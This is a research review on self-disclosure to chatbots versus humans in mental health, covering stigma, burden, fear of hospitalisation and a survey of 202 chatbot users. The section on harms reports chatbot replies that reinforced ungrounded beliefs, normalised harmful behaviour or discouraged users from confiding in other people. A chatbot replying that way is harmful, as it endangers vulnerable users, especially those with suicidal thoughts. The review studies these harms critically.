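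The density score is crude because it measures only the share of words that are first-person pronouns, emotion words or words about other people. "I love my family" would score very high, and "the voices came back on Tuesday" would score low.

The partner's own disclosures seem to have mattered more than whether the partner was labelled a chatbot or a person. In another study in the same paper, all the students believed they were talking to a person, but an AI had written some of the partners' answers. The AI's answers contained more self-disclosure than the human-written ones, and students who read them disclosed slightly more in return (34.8 against 33.3, p = .049). A chatbot's conversational style could therefore lead people to disclose more, even if knowing that it is a chatbot does not.

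### What people mean by "judgmental"

In *Judgmental Bot*, Raimi, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people expect less judgment from a chatbot, as much of this research assumes. One of the researchers, Sezgin Ayabakan of Temple University, had expected that they would. According to Temple University's *study questions whether chatbots are more judgmental their human counterparts* (2025), the team ran four experiments with between 290 and 1,105 participants, who watched videos of a patient talking to an agent. The researchers told some viewers that the agent was an AI and others that it was human, and changed nothing else.

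Viewers consistently thought the chatbot more judgmental than the human professional. The more judgmental it seemed, the less willing they were to use the service or disclose information to it.

The team then interviewed 41 people to find out why. The interviewees used "judgmental" to mean rushing to a conclusion without understanding the problem. They thought chatbots had no empathy or compassion and could not validate a person's feelings. According to Ayabakan, people fault chatbots for lacking abilities and humans for how they behave.

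This complaint differs from the fear behind anticipated stigma. Someone who hides panic attacks from a doctor may be afraid of looking weak, while someone who finds a chatbot judgmental in Ayabakan's sense expects to be misunderstood. Either could keep a person quiet, but the expectation of being misunderstood has more to do with how the chatbot replies than with having an audience. If the chatbot offers a helpline number after one sad sentence, for example, the user might see the same haste that the interviewees described.

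The design was also unlikely to reveal fear of exposure, because viewers were watching somebody else's screening and had no secret of their own at stake. They could still doubt whether a machine can understand a person, just as easily as if they were being screened themselves.

### What could reconcile the results

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested several of the possible explanations. In three studies with 1,951 people, they asked participants to recall an emotional experience from the past month, rate what they would expect from an AI and from a human listener, and choose which they would rather talk to. In two of the studies, they then randomly assigned people, regardless of their choice, to a five-minute text conversation with either a chatbot (GPT-4o in one study, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) or another participant, and told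 them which it was.

Participants expected the human to be more judgmental than the AI (d = 0.71), the reverse of what Ayabakan's viewers thought. They also expected the human to be more supportive (d = 0.43). Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, depending on the study.

Part of the disagreement about judgment may come from how the studies measured it. Shi and colleagues scored judgment and emotional support separately, so a participant could rate a stranger as both warmer and more judgmental than a chatbot. Ayabakan's interviewees did not separate the two, and treated a lack of understanding as a form of judgment. No experiment here used both sets of questions with the same people.

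The designs differ in other ways too.

| Experiment | What participants did | Human alternative | How the chatbot or virtual interviewer compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| USC, 2014 | Answered a real interview | Unseen operator | Less fear of disclosure |
| Alsaad and colleagues | Imagined a consultation | Doctor | Less willingness to disclose than face to face |
| Raimi and colleagues | Watched a patient on video | Mental health professional | Seemed more judgmental |
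| Laban's team, as reported by Dolan | Answered neutral personal questions | "Sam", a research assistant | Shorter answers with stronger emotion |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Swapped personal answers | Supposed fellow student | Shorter answers, equally dense in self-disclosure |
| Shi and colleagues | Rated both options, then talked about a real event | Another participant | Less judgment expected, more willingness to share |

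**Imagined or real disclosure.** People do not always rate a chatbot lower than a human in an imagined situation, so the fact that participants disclosed nothing is not enough reason to dismiss the two least favourable results, from Alsaad's and Raimi's teams. Participants in the studies by Shi and colleagues had not yet talked to anyone when they said they were more willing to share with the AI. Dennis (2020), a co-author of the *Judgmental Bot* paper, showed 371 people a COVID-19 screening session and found that they viewed a chatbot no less favourably than a human if they thought it equally able.

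Imagination seems to distort how much judgment people expect. After talking to a human stranger for five minutes, participants rated humans 1.23 points less judgmental than they had beforehand. Those who talked to an AI rated AI 0.52 points less judgmental. The gap between humans and AI had started at 1.32 points, so real conversations would have cut it to roughly 0.6. On this evidence, people who only imagine the conversation overrate the chatbot's advantage over a stranger. That error favors the chatbot, so it cannot explain why Alsaad's participants preferred the doctor. Nobody has yet tested the same mental health consultation both as an imagined scenario and as a real conversation.

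The pattern fits better with the role of the human in the comparison. The machine did better on fear or willingness when the human was a stranger with no professional role towards the participant, and worse when the human was a doctor or a mental health professional. People have a reason to tell a doctor that they hear voices, because the doctor can do something about it, while another research participant can offer only sympathy. They may therefore accept some risk of being judged by a doctor in return for help.

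The doctor described in a scenario may also be kinder than the doctors people have met. In *A Conditional Companion*, one participant compared a therapist to "a cold fish" and found ChatGPT friendlier. Another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with a language model than with a therapist or GP.

Confiding in friends and relatives carries different risks from confiding in strangers or professionals. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of companion chatbots said that a bot has no link to their social circle, so it cannot gossip about them or fall out with them. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of a system for changing health habits, people used the diary function to write about anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative. They reported sharing more than they normally would with other people, and one mentioned not wanting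 to bother friends. The diary entries were real disclosures, but the comparison with friends relies on what people remember telling them or suppose they would have told them.

Shi and colleagues found a hint that it matters who the human is. Before a separate 28-day study, they asked people whom they would rather talk to about personal matters, without specifying that the human would be a stranger. More people preferred a human. The researchers suggest that some had a close friend or therapist in mind, but both the participants and the question differed from those in the earlier studies. Settling this would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to a friend, a doctor, a stranger or a chatbot, and none of the experiments in the table did that.

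**Trust and privacy.** Alsaad and colleagues attribute their result mainly to a lack of trust in chatbots, along with worries about privacy and doubts that a machine's sympathy is genuine. They measured none of these. To support the point about trust, they refer to a mediation analysis, which tests whether one factor explains the effect of another, but they don't report one.

Other studies give the explanation little support. Laban's participants wrote more to Sam than to Chatbot D12, although they did not trust Sam significantly more. In the studies by Shi and colleagues, people expected the AI to be slightly more confidential than a stranger (d = 0.17), and confidentiality was the weakest of four predictors of whom they chose (odds ratio 1.36, compared with 2.25 for judgment and 3.25 for emotional support). However, these findings concern a research assistant and a stranger, neither of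 whom has a doctor's professional duty of confidentiality. Trust and privacy seem most likely to count against a chatbot when it is compared with a doctor, and that comparison remains untested.

Thinking about privacy could also make people either more or less open with a chatbot. The companion users who felt safe from gossip were thinking of privacy from people they knew, while someone asked to give a medical history to "MindGuideBot" might think first of the company that runs it.

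The explanation with the most direct test is that the result depends on whether people wanted to talk to a chatbot. Shi and colleagues found that people who had wanted an AI and got one rated the conversation above human conversations on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and wish to continue. People who had wanted a human but got the AI rated it higher only on satisfaction. The researchers had a language model score the empathy in the AI's replies and found no difference between the two groups.

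The groups had also started with different expectations. People who chose the AI expected far less judgment from it than from a human (d = 1.17), while people who chose the human expected no difference. An average over both groups is a poor description of either. Alsaad's team assigned people to the chatbot at random, so their average includes many who would never confide in one. Interviews with chatbot users mostly leave such people out, so both kinds of study could be right about the people they cover. However, Shi's team measured how people rated the conversation, and choice may have a weaker effect, or none, on how much people reveal.

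**First or repeated use.** All the experiments in the table involved a single session. In *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, Laban, George and colleagues (2020) had participants talk to a person, a humanoid robot and a voice assistant. Laban later told Dolan that in such earlier work, people tended to disclose more to the human when meeting the partner for the first time. This may be because an unfamiliar machine is awkward to talk to, in which case the difference should shrink with use.

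Familiarity can also make people more willing to talk to a human. After the conversations in the studies by Shi and colleagues, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The group sizes in the paper imply that about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had initially wanted the AI. Most of the gap therefore came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do it again, although the researchers stress how much one conversation with an AI can shift people's choices. They also acknowledge that some people may have answered strategically, asking for one kind of partner in the hope of getting the other.

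In the longer, 28-day study, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day, and their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The study measured whom people wanted to talk to, so it doesn't show whether they told the chatbot more as it became familiar.

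## Whether stigma itself draws people to chatbots

Someone may prefer a chatbot to a person for reasons unrelated to stigma, such as because it costs little, replies at once and needs no appointment. In the studies by Shi and colleagues, people who expected less judgment from an AI were more likely to choose it, but they were choosing a listener for any recent emotional experience, good or bad, and that experience may not have carried any stigma. To show that stigma is a cause, researchers have to change how much of it people face and see whether chatbots become more attractive.

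### Experiments that varied how shameful an illness was

In *Help me, Doctor AI?*, Reinhardt, Matthes and colleagues (2025) varied the stigma attached to an imagined health condition. They recruited 1,951 people from online panels in Austria, Denmark, France and Serbia, just under 500 in each country. Participants imagined being diagnosed with an unnamed condition that was either mild and temporary or serious and in need of ongoing treatment. In the low-stigma versions, the people around them were "likely to be understanding and supportive". In the high-stigma versions, others had misconceptions about the condition and saw it as "an undesirable, shameful health matter". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they intended to consult generative AI, a doctor and friends.

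Stigma made no detectable difference to whether people intended to use AI (p = .300). The test statistic implies a gap of about 0.06 points between the high-stigma and low-stigma groups, and the margin of error rules out a gap much larger than 0.17. Stigma also made no detectable difference to how AI compared with a doctor (p = .875) or, overall, with friends (p = .226). People strongly preferred the doctor, who averaged 5.7, while AI and friends both averaged 3.5.

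The one exception was that people were more inclined to ask AI than friends when the condition was mild but shameful. This interaction between stigma and severity just reached significance (p = .048), and the abstract's claim that stigma "significantly influenced preferences" depends on it. The analysis included twelve tests involving stigma across its three outcomes. If stigma had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one would fall below .05. The finding is plausible, since friends' opinions are the hardest to escape, but it needs to be replicated.

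The experiment could also have missed a real effect, because the high-stigma scenario was not very shaming. People who read it rated the condition's association with shame at an average of 3.61 out of 7, below the midpoint, compared with 2.70 for the low-stigma scenario. The scenarios also began with a diagnosis, so a doctor presumably already knew about the condition. Stigma often affects people earlier, when they are deciding whether to mention a symptom at all. Participants were also asking for information, which a person can do without admitting that the question is about them.

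Trust in AI predicted people's intentions far better than stigma or severity did, accounting for about 30% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. However, the researchers measured trust and did not vary it. They measured it partly by asking whether people could rely on generative AI for health issues, and someone who plans to ask an AI about their health will naturally say yes.

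Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, used a much stronger contrast in stigma. They had 249 students in China read an online consultation about either AIDS or heart disease, which they considered similarly serious. The adviser was a physician, an AI, or an AI working with physicians. Students rated AIDS as far more stigmatised than heart disease (5.17 against 2.68) and felt guiltier after reading about it. Yet stigma did not detectably change how the three advisers compared on any measure, including how comfortable students felt about disclosing personal information. Each combination of disease and adviser had only about 40 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it does show that a weak manipulation is not the only possible reason for Reinhardt's result.

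An older study, *Health chatbots acceptability moderated by perceived stigma and severity* (Miles, West and Nadarzynski, 2021), did find an effect. In 2019, before most people had used a language model, the researchers asked 237 British adults how willing they would be to consult a GP, a chatbot or a combination of the two about twelve health problems. For severe problems, the GP led the chatbot by 2.14 points on a five-point scale when the problem carried little stigma and by 1.35 points when it carried a lot. More than half of that difference came from people being less willing to see the GP, as one would expect if stigma drives people away from human listeners. Even for severe, highly stigmatised problems, the chatbot scored only 2.85, below the midpoint. For mild problems, people rated the GP and the chatbot about equally, regardless of stigma.

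Miles and colleagues found an effect of stigma only for severe problems, while Reinhardt and colleagues found one only for mild problems. The first study compared chatbots with a GP and the second compared them with friends, but the two results do not support each other. Miles and colleagues also varied stigma by changing the health problem itself, with examples including coughing up blood and severe depression with suicidal thoughts. People could have had a practical reason to find a chatbot more acceptable for depression than for coughing up blood, since it can discuss depression but cannot examine their lungs.

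These three experiments give little sign that stigma has a large effect on whom people say they would consult. All three asked about imagined consultations, and none was specifically about mental health.

### What users of Ash and ChatGPT reported

Surveys of people who already use chatbots seem to give stigma a larger role. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Two of the paper's four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company also supported a third author's research.

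The analysis covers only 395 of the 1,261 users who completed the survey, because only they wrote comments about therapy that the researchers could code. Two coders noted whether each person had mentioned shame or stigma, poor access (such as a waiting list) or cost as a barrier to therapy. The researchers compared these barriers with how helpful people thought Ash could be, rated from 1 to 5, and with the number of sessions recorded in the company's usage data.

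| Barrier to therapy | People who mentioned it | Difference in rated helpfulness | Difference in number of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame or stigma | 74 | 0.45 points higher (p < .001) | 20% fewer (p = .094) |
| Access | 69 | 0.31 points higher (p = .020) | 64% more (p < .001) |
| Cost | 96 | 0.13 points higher (p = .262) | 70% more (p < .001) |

People who mentioned shame thought more highly of Ash but did not use it more, and may have used it less. Those who could not get or afford a therapist used it most. Ash was free at the time, which probably partly explains why people who could not afford a therapist used it so much. The number of sessions is an imperfect measure of how much a chatbot matters to someone, because a person might need only one conversation to say something they have never told anybody. But if shame were the main reason people kept using Ash, we would expect those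 who mentioned it to have come back more often.

The link between shame and helpfulness appeared only among people who had seen a mental health professional. In that group, those who mentioned shame rated Ash 0.62 points higher than those who did not. Among people who had never seen a professional, the difference was 0.03 points. If people use a chatbot instead of a professional because of shame, the link should be clearest among those who have never seen one. But only 25 people in that group had mentioned shame and rated Ash, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference as large as the one in the full sample.

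The two groups had also answered different questions. The researchers asked people who had never seen a professional why they had not, and 73% gave usable answers. They invited everyone else to share "any other thoughts" about their experience with professionals, and only 30% did. People who respond to an invitation like that often have a complaint. Some described therapists who had dismissed them or made them uncomfortable. A person who felt judged by a therapist has good reason to prefer Ash, but the reason is that bad experience, and stigma had not stopped them from seeking care.

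Ash's users may also not represent people who confide in ChatGPT, because people with strong self-stigma may be the least willing to download a mental health app.

*As Effective as You Perceive It* (Hannah, Drake and colleagues, 2025) studied 73 people who had used ChatGPT for their own mental health difficulties, most of them students at an Australian university. Amount of use was unrelated to anticipated stigma (r = 0.07) or self-stigma (r = −0.01). People who found ChatGPT more helpful tended to report less anticipated stigma (r = −0.25). The correlation between perceived helpfulness and self-stigma was weaker and not significant (r = −0.17).

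The data do not establish that a helpful chatbot eases the fear of other people's judgment but leaves self-stigma unchanged, a pattern that would fit the idea of stigma buffering. With 73 people, correlations of −0.25 and −0.17 are too close to tell apart. The two kinds of stigma also correlated with each other at 0.80, so the questionnaire barely separated them.

Another result from the same study fits better with the theory that stigma draws people to chatbots. Among people who thought ChatGPT equally effective, Hannah and colleagues found that those who had used it more reported *more* anticipated stigma. This could mean that fear of judgment leads to heavier use, and that finding the chatbot helpful then reduces the fear, so the two effects cancel out in the raw correlation between use and stigma. But people who expect little judgment may find it easier to act on ChatGPT's advice, and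 so find it more helpful. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they could not tell which came first. The headline of the university's announcement, *AI chatbots could help reduce mental health stigma*, suggests a causal effect that a single survey cannot establish. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn against a similar inference in an opinion article titled *Disclosure is not destigmatization*.

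Hannah and colleagues also surveyed 324 people who had not used ChatGPT in this way, but excluded them from the analysis. Comparing the two groups would have shown whether users expected more judgment than non-users, which bears more directly on why people start.

*Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* studied people starting to use Clare, a mental health chatbot. Their main reasons for using it included avoiding face-to-face contact, managing nervousness and embarrassment, and keeping control. Only some of this is stigma, because a person can want control over a conversation without being ashamed of its subject, and people who are nervous about meeting a therapist may be nervous about meeting anyone.

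### Self-stigma and the decision to try a chatbot

Two other studies included people who had not already chosen a chatbot. *Understanding young adults' attitudes towards using AI chatbots for psychotherapy* (Hoffman, Oppert and Owen, 2024) measured self-stigma separately for therapy with a human and therapy with an AI. Young adults who would think less of themselves for seeing a human therapist had more negative attitudes to human therapy and more positive attitudes to AI therapy. This would be expected if self-stigma pushes people from human therapy to AI therapy.

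Conversely, people who would think less of themselves for using an AI therapist viewed AI therapy more negatively and human therapy more positively. Chatbots can therefore carry a stigma of their own, perhaps because confiding in one looks lonely or odd. *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*, a 2026 study, included interviews with patients with social anxiety, one of whom had not told friends about working with an AI therapist. The patients valued that nobody could see them using it, so privacy may have mattered more to them than any belief that a chatbot is a respectable place to seek help.

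Hoffman and colleagues measured people's attitudes, not their behaviour, which self-stigma predicts less well.

In *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, Kosyluk, Baeder and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring behaviour by offering people a chatbot they could actually use. In 2021 they surveyed American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They then invited the participants to try Tabatha, a chatbot with scripted replies that screened people for depression and suggested resources. Participants received the same payment whether or not they accepted. Of the 329 people in the analysis, 222 agreed.

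Among the 83 people who said they were currently distressed, each extra point on a standard scale of self-stigma about seeking help went with about 14% higher odds of accepting the offer of a chatbot. The researchers call this trait "label avoidance", meaning avoiding care so as not to be labelled mentally ill, but the scale measures self-stigma. This is the most direct evidence that people with more self-stigma are more willing to use a chatbot when offered one.

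The result is also fragile, because only 10 of the 83 distressed people declined and a few different decisions could have erased it (p = .04). In the full sample, the only predictors in the final model were symptoms and how useful people expected the chatbot to be. The paper's discussion lists perceived stigma instead of usefulness as a predictor, which contradicts its table. Because the researchers offered only a chatbot, they could not tell whether people with high self-stigma would have accepted a human counsellor just as readily. Across the full sample, 33 of those who declined said they preferred to talk to a human about their mental health.

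People may not want to use a chatbot even when stigma is less of a barrier. In a survey of American students, *Chatbot delivered mental health support attitudes and utilization*, respondents named stigma, cost and time less often as barriers to chatbot support than to traditional services. However, their attitudes to chatbots were much less positive (d = 1.18), and few used them for mental health. They also more often doubted that a chatbot would help, and these doubts seem to have outweighed the lower risk of stigma.

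### Why surveys of users cannot settle the question

A survey that includes only chatbot users can miss the effect of stigma on who starts using one. Suppose that half of 1,000 people with depression dread being judged, and that 40% of them start confiding in a chatbot, compared with 10% of the others. That gives 200 users from the first group and 50 from the second. If both groups then use the chatbot equally often, a survey of the 250 users will find no correlation between stigma and frequency of use, even though stigma made people four times as likely to start.

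It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that stigma draws people to chatbots when it doesn't. Suppose instead that a quarter of each group starts using a chatbot because it is free, and stigma plays no part in the decision. Those who fear judgment may still feel more relieved by the experience and rate it more highly. A survey of users would then find that higher stigma is associated with higher helpfulness ratings, as in the Ash study.

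Users who disliked the chatbot may also have left before the survey, so those who remain may seem more satisfied than everyone who tried it. Including people who have never used a chatbot would solve some of these problems but leave other explanations open. People in severe distress may both expect more judgment and try more sources of help, which could link stigma to chatbot use even if neither caused the other. Using a chatbot could also change how much judgment people expect, as Hannah and colleagues suggest. Researchers would need to measure stigma before people start using chatbots, and preferably alter it experimentally.

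To test whether stigma itself draws people to chatbots, researchers could recruit people who have a mental health problem, are not in treatment and have not yet discussed the problem with a chatbot. They would first measure participants' distress, how much they expect to be judged, their trust in AI and their access to care. They would then show a randomly chosen half something that reduces stigma. Kosyluk and colleagues point to videos of people describing their own mental health problems and recovery, which earlier research found effective. The other half would watch a video on an unrelated subject.

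Next, the researchers would make each person one real offer of a text conversation with either a counsellor or a chatbot, again chosen at random. Price, waiting time and length would be the same, so that neither was more convenient. The main outcomes would be whether people accepted and what they disclosed, for example whether someone who had reported suicidal thoughts on an earlier questionnaire mentioned them again. Everyone would need a way to reach a human in an emergency.

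If stigma draws people to chatbots, the anti-stigma video should increase uptake of the counsellor more than of the chatbot. If people choose chatbots mainly because they are cheap and quick, the video should barely change the gap in uptake between the two. Making them equally convenient should also have already removed most of the chatbot's appeal.

Shi and colleagues have already run part of this design by randomly assigning people to a real conversation with an AI or a human. They also changed the question order between studies to check whether making a choice had shaped people's beliefs about judgment. But they did not use counsellors as the human listeners, vary stigma, or measure how much people disclosed.

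By a standard calculation, the full study would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting whether the video changes the gap between counsellor and chatbot acceptance rates by ten percentage points. This assumes that about half of the people accept each offer. The video would also have to shift people's expectations more than Reinhardt's scenarios did, or another null result would be just as hard to interpret.

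## A survey of 202 chatbot users with recent mental health problems

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American adults with recent mental health problems why they chose a chatbot over a person when in distress. The most common answer was that they did not want to burden or worry anyone, followed by fear of judgment. The researchers also asked how chatbots had helped or harmed these users, and how a chatbot should reply to someone who is thinking about suicide.

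### How Reddit posts shaped the questions

The researchers started with Reddit because they wanted to base the survey on users' own accounts. They collected 3.3 million posts written in 33 communities between January 2023 and January 2026. Software then compared each sentence with sample sentences about using AI and about suicide risk, and kept the 2,008 posts that resembled both. The team analysed 230 posts and sorted their content into 27 codes, such as turning to AI because therapy costs too much. These codes became most of the survey's questions and answer options.

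One set of sample sentences for suicide risk expressed the feeling of being a burden, including "Everyone would be better off without me", so the filter was more likely to pick out posts about it. This could help explain why burden was among the survey's answer options, but not why so many people chose it.

The team recruited the 202 participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. In the same period, 51.5% had suicidal thoughts or wished to be dead, 20.8% hurt themselves without intending to die, and 10.4% stayed overnight in a hospital for their mental health. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

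Like the survey of Ash users, this one left out people who had never confided in a chatbot, so it cannot show what leads people to start. Its two questions about stigma were about whether people judged themselves for using AI and whether they feared that others would, not about the stigma of having a mental health problem. The only evidence on that kind of stigma comes from the reasons people gave.

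### Why they chose a chatbot over a person

Participants could select as many reasons as they liked from a list of nine, or write in their own.

| Reason for using AI for emotional support | Share who selected it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried that talking to someone would lead to judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
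| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the concern was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
| Afraid of what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

The other two options were that nobody they trusted was available at that moment and that they distrusted healthcare providers or the mental health system.

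Burden also came first when participants named their single most important reason, but only 17.8% chose it. Varadarajan and colleagues grouped burden, judgment and the two options about lacking a trusted person as interpersonal reasons. One of these was the most important reason for 49.0% of participants, compared with 18.8% for cost and delay. The researchers conclude that chatbots may fill both a gap in access to care and a "disclosure gap", in which people could get help but find it hard to open up.

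The list of options exaggerates that contrast because, as the researchers acknowledge, four options were interpersonal and only two concerned access. The average share per option was about 12% for the interpersonal options and 9% for the access options, which is much closer. Two of the interpersonal options also describe having nobody to talk to, which is a lack of access to support.

People in care may still lack help when they need it. Only 49.0% of participants were in therapy, so many of those counted as in care had a prescription but no therapist. Even a weekly appointment is little help during a panic attack at night.

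Two other surveys show how much the ranking of reasons depends on the question's format. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis to explain why in their own words. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) gave 349 Belgian users a list of reasons that included constant availability but not burden.

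| Survey | How people answered | Burden | Judgment | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varadarajan and colleagues | List of nine reasons | 62.4% | 53.0% | Cost 30.7%, delay 29.2% |
| Ajmani and colleagues | Own words | 26% | 33% | No access to a professional or peer 32% |
| Bernaerts and colleagues | List without burden | Six people wrote it in | Not listed | Constant availability 69%, cost 30% |

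Constant availability was by far the most common answer in Belgium, but the American list did not include it. Burden was the most common answer in the American survey but was rare in Belgium, where it was not listed and respondents had to think of it themselves. Cost was on both lists, and about 30% of respondents chose it in each survey.

The answers to Ajmani's open questions are probably the fairest guide to the relative importance of burden, judgment and access, because respondents raised these reasons without being prompted. They mentioned all three about equally often, as the gap between 26% and 33% is only three or four people. Burden is therefore a common reason for choosing a chatbot, but we can't say it is the main one.

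The 53.0% figure for judgment probably overestimates how many people anticipated stigma, because the option combined judgment with misunderstanding. Someone who expects a friend to say "but you seem so happy" may select it without fearing that the friend will think less of them. Interviewees in the *Judgmental Bot* study also combined these two fears.

### How burden differs from stigma

Stigma requires a negative attitude, whether society's, a listener's or one's own. A person can fear being a burden even when no one holds such an attitude. Suppose the woman with panic attacks has a kind sister who would think no less of her, but who has a newborn and barely sleeps. The woman may say nothing to spare her sister the worry, and she would still have that reason if there were no stigma.

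Someone who worries about burdening others still expects to lose something herself by asking for help. She may feel guilty or use up a sister's goodwill. One of Varadarajan's participants expected to have to repay emotional support by being useful, which is the indebtedness that Nelson-Le Gall described among pupils decades earlier. Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026) describe another loss in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, based on online discussion groups with 30 Americans aged 18 to 24 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Some held back even from people they knew cared about them, partly because they feared those people would start watching them for warning signs.

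People can worry about burdening others even when they have someone to confide in. In the American survey, 126 people selected this worry but only 81 said they had no one they trusted, so at least 45 selected the worry without saying they had no one to trust.

People can also worry about burdening professionals. Students interviewed for *Understanding University Students' Experiences of Engaging With AI and Apps* felt guilty about taking up the time of overstretched health workers. Some of the 27.7% who thought their concern was not serious enough for professional help may have felt the same way.

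Psychologists use a similar term, perceived burdensomeness, for something more severe. In the interpersonal theory of suicide, it is the belief that one is a liability to others and that they would be better off without one. The theory treats this belief as a cause of suicidal desire. *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk*, a 2026 study, calls it "self-focused and socially evaluative", which brings it closer to self-stigma. Varadarajan's question did not measure this belief. A person can want to avoid burdening a tired sister one night without thinking that she would be better off if they were dead.

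People who believe they are a burden seem less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts. In *The role of perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness in suicide disclosure likelihood*, McBride, Parrish and colleagues (2026) asked 111 adults with psychiatric disorders how likely they would be to tell each person close to them about future suicidal thoughts. Those who felt more of a burden rated themselves less likely to tell others (r = −0.36, or −0.25 after adjusting for depression). The link was stronger for those who felt that they did not belong (r = −0.50, or −0.43 adjusted). Both results are about what people expect to do, which may not closely match what they actually do, since the Swiss study found only a weak link between intentions and behaviour.

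People may also overestimate how much of a burden they are. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated the inconvenience. If the same is true in a mental health crisis, which nobody has shown, someone who always takes their worries to a chatbot might never find out that a friend would have been glad to listen. One of Varadarajan's participants, aged 21, suspected that they had pushed people away and used the fear of burdening them as an excuse.

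### Fear of what a professional might do

About a fifth of participants (21.3%) were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and nobody would be there to watch him if the participant went into hospital. This fear is also about personal consequences rather than stigma, because the person is afraid of losing control over what happens next.

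Studies of people who hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians suggest that fear of consequences such as involuntary hospitalisation is widespread. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (Blanchard and Farber, 2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden such thoughts. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalised against their will. Shame and embarrassment were secondary. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a 2026 analysis of TikTok posts, found that 34.4% presented disclosure as leading to punishment, such as hospitalisation, while only 4.4% concerned being a burden.

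Internal feelings were more prominent in a larger study. Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, analysed answers from 6,770 people in 12 countries who had ever had suicidal thoughts. In the United States, 48.2% had hidden these thoughts from a clinician, compared with 7.2% in Taiwan. The most common type of reason for hiding them was "negative internal experiences" (35.6%).

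If a safeguard lets a chatbot bring in another person, it matters a great deal who that person is, because users fear different things. Someone who fears burdening their family may accept a crisis counsellor but dread an alert to their mother, while someone who fears hospitalisation may prefer that the chatbot alert their mother.

### Similar benefits, unequal harms

Three-quarters of participants (74.8%) said their conversations were often or very often helpful, and only 3.0% reported harmful experiences that often. People with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits, but those with suicidal thoughts reported more of nearly every kind of harm.

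| Reported more by people with suicidal thoughts | Difference (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-facilitating replies | 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.86 |
| Reliance on AI | 0.47 | 0.19 to 0.74 |
| Harmful or destabilising experiences | 0.42 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| Attachment to a particular AI | 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.64 |
| Judging themselves for using AI | 0.33 | 0.06 to 0.62 |

At d = 0.57, a person with suicidal thoughts would report more harm-facilitating replies than a person without them about 66 times in 100.

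A reply counted as "harm-facilitating" if it reinforced an ungrounded belief (which 46.0% of all participants had experienced at least rarely), encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour (28.2%), or discouraged the user from talking to other people (14.4%). At least one of these had happened to 54.0% of participants. The share was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among people with them, and 90.5% among the 21 who had been in a psychiatric hospital.

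People who used chatbots more for emotional support did not report noticeably more of these replies (r = 0.07), so heavier use does not explain the pattern. A likelier explanation is that conversations about suicide or self-harm give a chatbot more opportunities to respond badly, for example by normalising self-harm. Alternatively, people in a worse state may interpret replies more harshly, although they rated the benefits no lower. The replies could also have made some people worse, but the survey can't show which came first because participants answered only once, about the past year.

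These figures also depend on users recognising a bad reply. Someone who still holds a paranoid belief is unlikely to report that a chatbot reinforced an ungrounded belief, so the 46.0% may be too low. The people a chatbot harmed most severely may also have been too ill to take a paid survey.

On the reliance scale, 21.8% of participants scored at or above the midpoint. Reliance was higher among the 16.3% who said AI was the only support they used for their mental health. Of that group, 70% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 48% of other participants. Yet they were no more distressed over the past month than the others and used AI no more often. This group may differ because they had no other support to turn to, but the survey can't show whether AI had replaced other support or whether they had none to begin with.

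### How a chatbot should respond to a suicide disclosure

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to imagine that someone tells a chatbot, "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it." They then ranked six possible replies from most to least appropriate:

1. Show standard crisis resources immediately, before continuing the conversation.
2. Acknowledge what the user said, then show standard crisis resources.
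3. Connect the user to a human immediately.
4. Ask a few questions about safety and context, then give more tailored resources or next steps.
5. Ask what kind of help the user wants, and stay in the conversation while offering options.
6. Keep talking, and mention resources only if the user requests them or is clearly in immediate danger.

Respondents ranked acknowledging the user and then showing crisis resources highest, ahead of showing the resources straight away. They were split on connecting the user to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. If they had ranked the replies at random, each figure would have been about 17%.

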